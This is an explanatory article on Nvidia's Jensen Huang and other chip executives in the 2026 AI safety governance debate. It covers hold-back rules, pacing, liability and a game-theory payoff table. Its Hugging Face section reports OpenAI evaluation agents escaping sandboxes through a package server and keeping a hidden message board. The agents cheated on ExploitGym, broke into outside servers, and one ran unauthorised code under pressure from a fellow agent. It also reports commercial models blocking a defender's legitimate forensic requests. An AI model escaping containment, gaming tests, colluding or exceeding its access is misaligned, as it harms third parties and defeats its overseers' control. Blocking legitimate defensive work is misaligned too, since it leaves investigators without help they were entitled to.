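# Chip companies and AI safety governance: what they say, what they do and whether they should have a role

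## What do chip companies have to do with AI safety?

Chip companies design and make the processors that developers use to train and run AI. For years, public debate about AI safety focused mostly on the laboratories that build the models. Chips came up mainly in discussions of export controls, the government rules on which chips a company may sell to which countries and buyers. In 2026, the chief executives of chip companies, especially Jensen Huang of Nvidia, became prominent in the debate. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI had broken out of a test and into another company's servers, and people in the industry had begun asking for ways to slow down.

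### The supply chain

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the large, repetitive calculations used to train and run AI models. People in the field call the computing power these chips provide "compute". AI labs depend on several industries for their compute.

The chip supply chain starts with equipment makers such as ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Foundries buy those machines and manufacture chips that other firms design. The largest foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the leading AI chips of both Nvidia and AMD. Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD design the processor, order it from the foundry and sell the finished product.

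Most of those chips go to cloud operators, which put them in data centres and either use them or rent them out. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. The frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are at the end of the chain and develop the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total in May at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. The labs used less than half of that, though Epoch AI calls its estimates for them more tentative than its usual work.

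A chip designer is often two contracts away from the models trained on its chips. Nvidia sells chips to a cloud operator, which rents them to a lab, and only the lab knows in any detail what it is building.

Google is an exception because it occupies several links in the supply chain at once. It designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, runs a cloud business and owns a frontier lab. At the end of 2025 it held more AI compute than any other company, a lead Epoch AI attributes to the TPUs.

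### Nvidia's share and its other businesses

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on how it is measured. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a set of slides from the Japanese bank, gave it over 80 percent of the AI accelerator market in February, presumably by sales. Its share by computing power is a little over 60 percent, and Google and Amazon make up most of the rest. The two figures probably differ partly because Google and Amazon keep many of their own chips, which are not counted as sales. All of these numbers are inexact because most designers do not disclose how many chips they sell, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Nvidia discloses more than the others, but analysts still have to estimate the number from its revenue.

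Total AI computing capacity is growing fast enough that a company's share of it can shift quickly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts average growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year. Google's part of the total has jumped recently. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google with finished TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. In October OpenAI said that it planned to buy TPUs, and Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing tied roughly $400 billion of compute commitments to them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One analyst expects Google to build more accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells, according to Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*.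 Even if that single forecast, for a year still some way off, proves wrong, Nvidia is not the only company through which labs get compute.

Nvidia does more than sell chips. It publishes its own AI models, the Nemotron family, which anyone can download. It sells software for building and running agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also invests in AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and is one of the six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. These activities matter when Huang, its chief executive, discusses whether a product is safe enough to ship or how fast the labs should go, because his company ships models and agent software itself and is the labs' supplier and part-owner.

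### Rules on release and rules on development

AI safety governance means the laws, standards, audits, commitments and company procedures meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. Some of these govern how a product is developed, and others govern how it is released. People often confuse the two when they argue about governance.

Release rules set when a developer may let customers use a model. The simplest is the hold-back rule, under which a developer doesn't release an AI product until it is safe. Governments can impose something similar. In the early summer of 2026, the Trump administration's export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and officials' concerns about GPT-5.6's capabilities forced OpenAI to delay the full launch and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,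 OpenAI, and Meta*, attributes both episodes to a policy with few rules and little transparency.

A rule on development applies earlier, while the lab is still training and testing. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how one might work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, other developers then do the same, and everyone investigates before resuming. The proposal lists antitrust law as one obstacle, since competitors who agree to stop work together may be breaking it. Measures of this kind are forms of pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging AI development so that safety work can keep up.

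Chips matter both to rules about releasing models and to rules about slowing development, but more directly to the second kind. A lab can obey a release rule and still run whatever it likes on the processors it rents. Slowing development means limiting what the lab runs on those processors or how many it has.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement and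 did not know whose agents they were.

Five days later, OpenAI said they were its own. OpenAI (2026) gave a preliminary account on July 21, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gave a much fuller one on August 26.

OpenAI had been running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. One of them, ExploitGym, requires an agent to find and use a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI ran its models without the full safeguards used in its products, to see the most they could do. It relied on sandboxes to contain them, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The agents could install software only through an internal package server, which was connected to the internet.

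The agents got out through the server. During training runs in May, they had found that they could leave files on it for one another, and later that they could make it send requests to the internet. One internal team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the server in early July did not understand its significance. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' improvised message board. The evaluations then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

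They mostly used it to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered any of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but found nothing useful there. They then used credentials exposed on the public internet and a chain of previously unknown flaws to gain administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's server clusters. From July 13 they also attacked OpenAI's own network, and eventually took full control of a research cluster.

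Oddly, most of the agents already had the right answer. They had read the test's published paper and code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes a few who called the activity unethical in their written reasoning. Another agent was at first unwilling to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

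Agents running on an internal research model, which the public could not use, carried out the main break-in. OpenAI called it a "pre-release" model on July 21, but clarified a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Nolan described on July 29 as newly released, also took part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The copies of Sol in the test ran with reduced safeguards, so they were not quite the product that customers had. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than a hundred.

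A hold-back rule would have done little here, because the model that led the attack was never going on sale and the damage happened during development. Better containment and monitoring might have stopped the attack. OpenAI had tools for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but it describes the system as it stood in August, when the company already knew what to look for.

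Restrictions on released models also hindered the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could download and run on its own machines.

Most of this account comes from the two companies involved, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how it is told. But OpenAI gave two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, enough access to investigate the models' behaviour, and they published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later paced its own development voluntarily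 by pausing reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

### The calls to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of the frontier labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to back an international effort to build them. The signatories were particularly worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause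 now.

They went to the government because of competition. A lab that slows down alone risks losing its place to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names this problem after the puzzle in which two parties each do worse by looking after themselves. An agreement would also need a way to check that everyone had really slowed down.

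Within days the statement had more than 1,200 signatures. A copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other employers combined. Apart from Google's employees, the signatories were almost all from companies that use chips, and the specialist companies that design and make chips had next to no part in the statement.

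On September 3, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI responded to the summer's reports of agents hacking real companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called the behaviour a "warning shot", the phrase OpenAI had used a week earlier.

Then, on September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called outright for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It came out days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei writes that he changed his mind about speed because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors and because of the Hugging Face incident. He concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal,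 but he thinks a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years spent on alignment research (getting models to do what their developers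 intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He also says a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Even if Amodei is sincere, the conflict of interest remains, and it is at least as great for a company that makes its money selling chips to AI developers.

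## What have chip executives said about AI safety?

Most of what the public has heard from chip executives about AI safety has come from Jensen Huang. Between November 2025 and September 2026 he talked about it at a royal prize-giving, on podcasts, to investors, at a software company's conference and on Sunday morning television. He discussed how likely a catastrophe is, how fast companies should work, when they should release a product and what governments should do. Some of his statements contradict each other, while others only seem to because they answer different questions.

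### From the King's letter to the summer of 2026

On November 5, 2025, King Charles presented Huang and six other pioneers of machine learning with the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Two of the others, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are among the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from AI. The King also gave Huang a letter containing a copy of his own address to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to Business Chief's *Why Did King Charles Warn Nvidia's CEO on the Risks of AI?* Huang told reporters afterwards that the King "cares very deeply about AI safety" and wanted everyone to advance safety along with the technology, according to The Independent's *King warns of AI risks as he hands out awards*. Huang was mostly summarizing the King's views, and the only commitment he made was to read the letter "thoroughly".

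Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has repeatedly dismissed predictions that AI will destroy humanity. Late in 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI doomsday is "never going to happen", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan*. When an interviewer raised Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, Huang avoided a direct answer, TechSpot reports. On another occasion he called a 20 percent figure "ridiculous", according to index.vn. In January 2026, he complained on the No Priors podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "science fiction narrative". He also made a rare concession to the pessimists, saying it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either them or the optimists entirely, according to Slashdot's *CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, which quotes both remarks.

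At a panel at Nvidia's technology conference on March 19, someone asked Jensen Huang how Anthropic could have better handled its messy contract negotiations with the Pentagon. He praised the wish to warn people about what AI can do, then added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good." Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) presents this as advice to the whole industry. By early May he was less polite about some of his fellow chief executives, as Fortune's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (2026) reports.

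In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that AI was like the car, which people portrayed as a killer of children until society built pavements and crossings and stopped letting children play in the street. He also stressed a need for government regulation and safety standards, according to Boak (2026), in *Society must change in era of artificial intelligence, says Nvidia boss*. This is his most favourable comment on regulation, but Boak paraphrases it, so it is hard to tell whether he meant new rules or existing ones. Speaking about his closeness to the US president, Huang said that Donald Trump "calls me in the middle of the night", a remark that became the headline of Boak (2026), in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*.

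In July he sounded much more wary of government. Axios (2026) interviewed him in Fort Worth, Texas, at the opening of part of a factory that makes AI systems for Nvidia. He called predictions that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He wanted policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and to avoid restricting the technology because of scenarios that have not happened. He suggested that some companies talk about safety because they hope for regulations that favour them. When asked, he said he feared that the Trump administration might overcorrect. Axios published the interview on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

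### Ten days in September

In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Over the next ten days or so, Huang spoke about AI safety at five events or interviews.

The first was a Goldman Sachs conference for investors in San Francisco on September 10. Huang said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because "the industry is getting ready to launch some products", and that there was no better way to create demand than to create a problem (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face was real, and nobody staged it to sell a product, though security companies do profit from alarm and Huang may be right about some of them.

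Amodei's call for a slowdown came out two days later, on a Saturday. On Monday, September 14, Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump phoned him. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the crowd, "The robots will not be taking over," and called the whole thing "a hoax". He blamed the push to slow AI down on politics and possibly China.

Accounts differ on how far Huang went along with this. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that he agreed with the president. Huang said "you saw through all of that", which PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* takes as agreement that the warnings are a hoax. But Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that Huang never used the word "hoax". He was talking to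 the president in front of a crowd, where few chief executives would dispute the president's wording.

Huang was more careful when Trump was not on the call. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he credited Coxon with "great courage" and said people should take warnings from whistleblowers seriously, but dismissed apocalyptic predictions as "not grounded in science". An AI company that feels it has lost control should pause or pace its work, he said. He also argued that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

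The next day he spoke at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, interviewed both Amodei and Huang during the same keynote. Amodei asked the industry to imagine a carmaker that hears of a rival's brake failure. He argued that even if the carmaker believes its own safety record is the best, it should check that record first and then help set standards for everyone.

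Huang, by contrast, told the Dreamforce conference, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," and urged the industry to run as fast as it can (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He wanted companies to police their own releases instead. A company that isn't confident in a product's "functionality, capability or safety" should not release it, he said, calling this "a very obvious thing to do" (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce*). He again called the choice between speed and safety a false one, arguing that developers can pace their work until they are confident in a product and that the market will play its part too. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news service, notes that this put him close to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Mike Johnson, the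 Speaker of the House, who both wanted AI companies to manage safety largely by themselves.

### The Scottish summit

On September 17, two days after Dreamforce, Huang attended a meeting at Dumfries House, the Ayrshire headquarters of King Charles's charity. The King had invited about 30 senior figures to discuss how AI could benefit society, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs private discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting. A royal official had said beforehand that the King would not offer his own views, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, but his opening remarks were fairly direct. He called the substance and pace of AI development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure", and asked whether people did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

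Huang spoke after him and said that companies should hold back any product that isn't yet safe and "keep engineering". He added that the industry had always done this and should continue, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). Betz's *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (2026) used a shorter version in its headline, "If it's not ready, just hold it back". At the same summit, Huang projected that Nvidia's chip sales would double.

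He gave reporters a fuller version, which *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes from Politico. He said the security problems of the time were "due to products that had not been ready for release". He said companies should test products strictly in sealed laboratories before the public gets them, as a manufacturer tests a car or an aircraft engine, and he also used an omelette as an example. He called all of this "good old-fashioned engineering".

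He argued that governments should regulate the products that use AI. He objected to treating AI like social media, because social media is a product and AI is a technology that goes into many products. Healthcare, transport and entertainment already have their own rules, he said, and authorities should watch for cases where a use of AI "goes wrong" and add laws when needed.

*We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced no commitments. This is not very surprising, because it was a private discussion hosted by a monarch who cannot make policy.

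### "0% chance"

The following day, CBS released part of correspondent Jo Ling Kent's interview with Huang, and it broadcast the full interview on Sunday, September 20. Huang wanted companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", a phrase in the headline of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). He said they should do so "irrespective of anyone else", according to Dina's account of the excerpt, though he also said the industry would never ship products before they were ready.

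Huang then said of the year 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world" (Hussein, 2026, *There’s a ‘0% chance’ AI will end the world by 2030*). He was presumably answering people like Coxon, who had spoken of the end of the decade. He called such predictions "doomsday narratives" (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*) and said it was irresponsible to scare people. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he again preferred existing laws to new ones. His tone had hardened since March, when he thought scaring people was "less good" than warning them.

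### Other hardware executives

Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said on October 6 that innovation and safety can proceed together, which is close to Huang's point about the false choice. Almost everyone in the debate could accept that claim, including Amodei, whose plan has companies training models throughout. They disagree about what to do when a company finds that its safety work has fallen behind.

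Google also designs chips, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called in July for a global standards organisation for AI, based in the United States. He and Huang disagree about how far the technology has come. Hassabis said at Dumfries House that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) was a few years away. Huang had declared shortly before the summit that it had already arrived, and in the same week called for another 400,000 processors to come online. Huang is the more relaxed of the two, and someone who believes that such AI is already here, and sees the world carrying on, might well take comfort from that.

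The heads of TSMC, ASML, Samsung, SK Hynix, Broadcom, Intel and Arm have been much less prominent. If any of them took a public position on the September proposals, it attracted little notice. Most of their companies sell to other hardware companies, so reporters may not think to ask them about the behaviour of AI models. People who talk about "the chip industry's view" of AI safety usually mean Huang's view.

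### Do Huang's statements fit together?

His most consistent claim is about release. At Dreamforce, in Scotland and on CBS, he said in different words that a company should not ship a product until it is ready. He also called for speed at Dreamforce and on CBS. The two positions are compatible if "fast" describes the work before release and "hold back" describes the decision to release. A manufacturer, for example, can design an aircraft engine as quickly as its engineers are able, then test it without hurrying and keep it off aircraft until it passes.

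This reading of the slogan works only if nothing dangerous gets out before the final check. Something did in the Hugging Face incident, so it is wrong to blame that incident on a product that was not ready for release. Huang's remark about sealed laboratories is more useful here because it addresses containment during testing. His full position seems to be that companies should test in isolation and then hold back whatever fails, but the slogan includes only the second step.

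His remarks about speed look harder to reconcile. On Monday, he said companies that felt out of control should pause or pace themselves. By Friday, he was saying the industry should go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did. Dina thinks the first remark is close to the pacing proposals and the second is the opposite. Dina also places the remarks weeks apart, but they came out within four days of each other, so a slow change of mind is unlikely to explain the difference.

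They are probably closer than Dina suggests. The pacing proposals would slow the whole frontier together, with common limits and outside checks, and Huang has never asked for any of that. He describes a pause that a company imposes on itself when it feels it has lost control, while its competitors carry on. This fits well enough with "irrespective of anyone else", since each company would decide its own pace. But it depends on the company noticing that it has lost control. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the early signs that summer and didn't feel out of control, so Huang's condition would not have made them stop.

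He contradicts himself most plainly on regulation. In June, according to Boak, he said that government regulation and safety standards were needed. In September he said that no new laws or regulations were needed, and two days later that governments should add laws whenever they are needed. The two September statements are consistent if he meant that no new laws are needed yet. The June statement is consistent with them too if he was thinking of the rules that already cover cars and medicines, or of standards that companies adopt voluntarily. That is a generous interpretation, and few people who heard only the June interview would have predicted the Dreamforce speech. From July onwards, he has consistently opposed restricting the technology over harms that have not happened yet.

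Huang says that predictions of extinction are "not grounded in science". This is a reasonable claim about the evidence, since nobody has a well-tested method for estimating such a probability. But the same lack of a method makes it hard to defend his own estimate of 0 percent as scientific. He may have meant the number loosely, as people do on television. The estimate also covers only the end of the world, and only until 2030, so it doesn't contradict Amodei's worry that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within a year.

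Much of Huang's case on regulation still depends on that number, or one close to it. Adding laws after something goes wrong is a sensible way to deal with harms that a society can recover from, and it is roughly how governments have handled cars and aircraft. It fails if the first serious accident is irreversible. Someone who thinks the chance of that is even 1 percent could accept everything Huang says about testing and release and still want some of the rules in place beforehand.

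## Is "hold it back until it is safe" a sound rule?

Three days after CBS broadcast its interview with Huang, The New York Times published a longer one, which its columnist Ezra Klein had recorded for his podcast. Much of the conversation was about the Hugging Face incident, and Huang had to defend the hold-back rule to Klein, who knew the obvious objections to it.

### Huang's argument

Huang told Klein, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). The reasoning is roughly that nobody can make a company release a product it thinks is unsafe, and that the law already makes the company pay if it releases one anyway and people get hurt. On this view, a sensible company will wait without a new law or an agreement with its competitors.

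Klein brought up the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by then by more than 1,300 lab employees, which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this. "These are companies with agency," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, and he could not accept that some 400 million Americans were pushing them to launch untested products. Some chief executives wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability law before they would slow down. Huang said this was new to him and the logic baffled him, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

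When asked about new rules, Nvidia's CEO said, "we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it." He was not against regulation as such, but he considered the labs' current alarm a "distraction" (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*).

Klein's best objection was that OpenAI had not released the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so telling the company not to ship them would have changed nothing. Huang replied that the incident showed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. By alignment he meant ruling out certain methods software might use to achieve its goal. If labs had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great.

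This remedy is much harsher than anything in Amodei's plan. But it applies only to a lab that admits it cannot contain its experiments, and labs have strong reasons not to admit that. OpenAI, for example, said that its monitoring had fallen short over the summer and had since improved. Somebody would also need the authority to close a lab. An American court can order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but only after someone sues and persuades a judge that serious harm is likely, and most of the evidence would be inside the lab.

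### What the rule leaves out

Huang is right that a lab can decline to launch a product, but it has less control over whether a model leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a copy on a public forum.

The rule also protects only people outside the company, and only from the finished product. Labs use their models internally well before customers get them, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. At the All-In Summit, Huang discussed one such use, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. He said some people had turned the term into a weapon to suggest that the technology would spiral out of control. According to Wallstreetcn, he argued that a company can do this work internally as long as it evaluates and tests the product before releasing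 it.

His argument would be stronger if unreleased models had less access than released ones. A model under development may have access to the lab's code, its computing clusters and the training of its successor, which is more than most customers would allow. If that model is deceptive, keeping it from the public still leaves it where it could do a lot of damage. The lab can contain it during tests by running it on a sealed machine, but containment is less suited to everyday work, because the model needs access to real systems to be of much use to the staff.

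Some releases are also impossible to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later, restrict who uses it or withdraw it. But if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), anyone can download the model, run it privately and train the safeguards out of it. If a serious flaw turns up later, the company can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. The company therefore has to test before release for whatever people may do with the model for years afterwards.

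Nvidia has a large stake in the release of open models. It publishes the Nemotron models and now owns Hugging Face, as TechSpot notes. Huang told Klein that open models had gone from 20 percent of the market to 70 percent, according to Wallstreetcn, though that figure depends heavily on what one counts. Open models also have safety benefits. Hugging Face needed one to investigate its own break-in, and outside researchers can find faults in a published model that its developer missed. But a company in doubt can always publish later, so doubt is a better reason to delay an open model than one the company can switch off.

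### Who pays when something goes wrong

Huang told Klein that a company shipping unsafe products risks civil and perhaps criminal liability, and called the liability "incredible". How much a company would have to pay depends on where the harm happens, who suffers it and whether there was a product at all.

In the United States, product liability comes mostly from state law. The seller of a defective product generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, in some cases even if the seller was careful. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenage user's suicide to go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle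 in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question.

The European Union has gone further by treating software, including AI systems, as a product under its new Product Liability Directive, which member states have until December 9, 2026 to write into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to help people sue AI developers for negligence, but it announced in February 2025 that it would drop the plan.

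Neither body of law fits the Hugging Face incident well. The European directive gives a manufacturer a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. It also compensates only individuals and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. American product liability normally requires a sale or something similar, and courts usually refuse product claims for purely financial losses.

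Hugging Face could still have tried to sue OpenAI for negligence, which does not require a product, so Huang has a point about how far existing law reaches. But Nvidia, which owns Hugging Face, also holds shares in OpenAI and may be unwilling to sue it. A criminal case looks even less likely, because the main American hacking statute punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

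Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $5 billion, because it can lose only what it is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount that insurers are willing to cover.

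Huang doubts that disasters on this scale are realistic. When Klein asked about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI destroys society, Huang called it irresponsible and recalled that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists. That advice did turn out badly, but a poor forecast about one profession is weak evidence about catastrophes. And Huang himself wants labs closed before they run experiments that no lab can contain, rather than relying on lawsuits for the worst case.

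### Can one company afford to wait?

An example with invented numbers makes the employees' claim about competition easier to judge. Two firms each have a new model that is not yet safe, and each can release it or wait. The figures below show what one firm gains or loses from each choice, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | −1 | −6 |
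| **Firm releases** | 4 − L | −L |

If both wait, each loses 1 from the delay. A firm that waits alone loses 6 because its customers go to the rival, which gains 4 from them. L is the expected liability of a firm that releases, or the chance that it will have to pay multiplied by the amount.

Suppose L is 2. If the rival waits, the firm gets 2 by releasing and −1 by waiting. If the rival releases, the firm gets −2 by releasing and −6 by waiting. Releasing is better in both cases, even if the firm has all the agency Huang says it has. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and each gets −2. If both had waited, each would have got −1.

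If L is 7 instead, a firm that releases gets −3 when its rival waits and −7 when its rival releases, while a firm that waits gets −1 and −6 in the same two cases. Each firm therefore waits whatever the other does, and they have nothing to negotiate. The same is true for any L above 6. Huang's argument in effect assumes that real labs are in this position.

When L is between 5 and 6, each firm does best by copying the other. With L at 5.5, for instance, a firm that releases while its rival waits gets −1.5, slightly worse than if both wait, but a firm that waits while its rival releases still gets the worst result of all. Firms in this range will wait without the threat of a penalty if each has good reason to believe that the other is waiting. When L is below 1, both firms would rather release together than wait together, and an agreement between them would do nothing for the public.

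In this example, relief from antitrust law and relief from product liability law have opposite effects, although Huang mentions them together as though they were the same kind of special pleading. Relief from product liability lowers L, which makes releasing more attractive, so he is right to be suspicious of it. Relief from antitrust law does not change L, but it lets the firms agree to wait. When L is 2, such an agreement would raise each firm's payoff from −2 to −1, provided that the firms could check on each other and punish cheating, since either would still gain by breaking the agreement.

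An agreement among labs to wait faces a real legal obstacle. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving. American courts have also been unsympathetic to safety as a reason for not competing. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The plaintiffs' suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to wait could protect the leading labs from competition even if it made no one safer.

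The example simplifies a good deal. A firm whose product misbehaves loses customers as well as court cases, which has much the same effect as a higher L. This is presumably what Huang means when he says that the market will play its part. With more than two firms, though, the public gets the unsafe model as soon as the least cautious firm releases it. The loss to a firm that waits while its rivals release also depends on how long it waits and what else it has to sell, and the record of real companies helps somewhat in judging that loss.

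### Models that companies have held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, in February 2019 but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy.

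At the All-In Summit, Huang listed GPT-2 and Llama 3, a later Meta model, among the systems that people had wrongly thought too dangerous to release, according to Wallstreetcn. The fears about GPT-2 do look exaggerated now. But OpenAI did what Huang recommends when it held back a product it was unsure about and released it once it was more confident. If companies follow his rule, some of the models they hold back will turn out to have been harmless.

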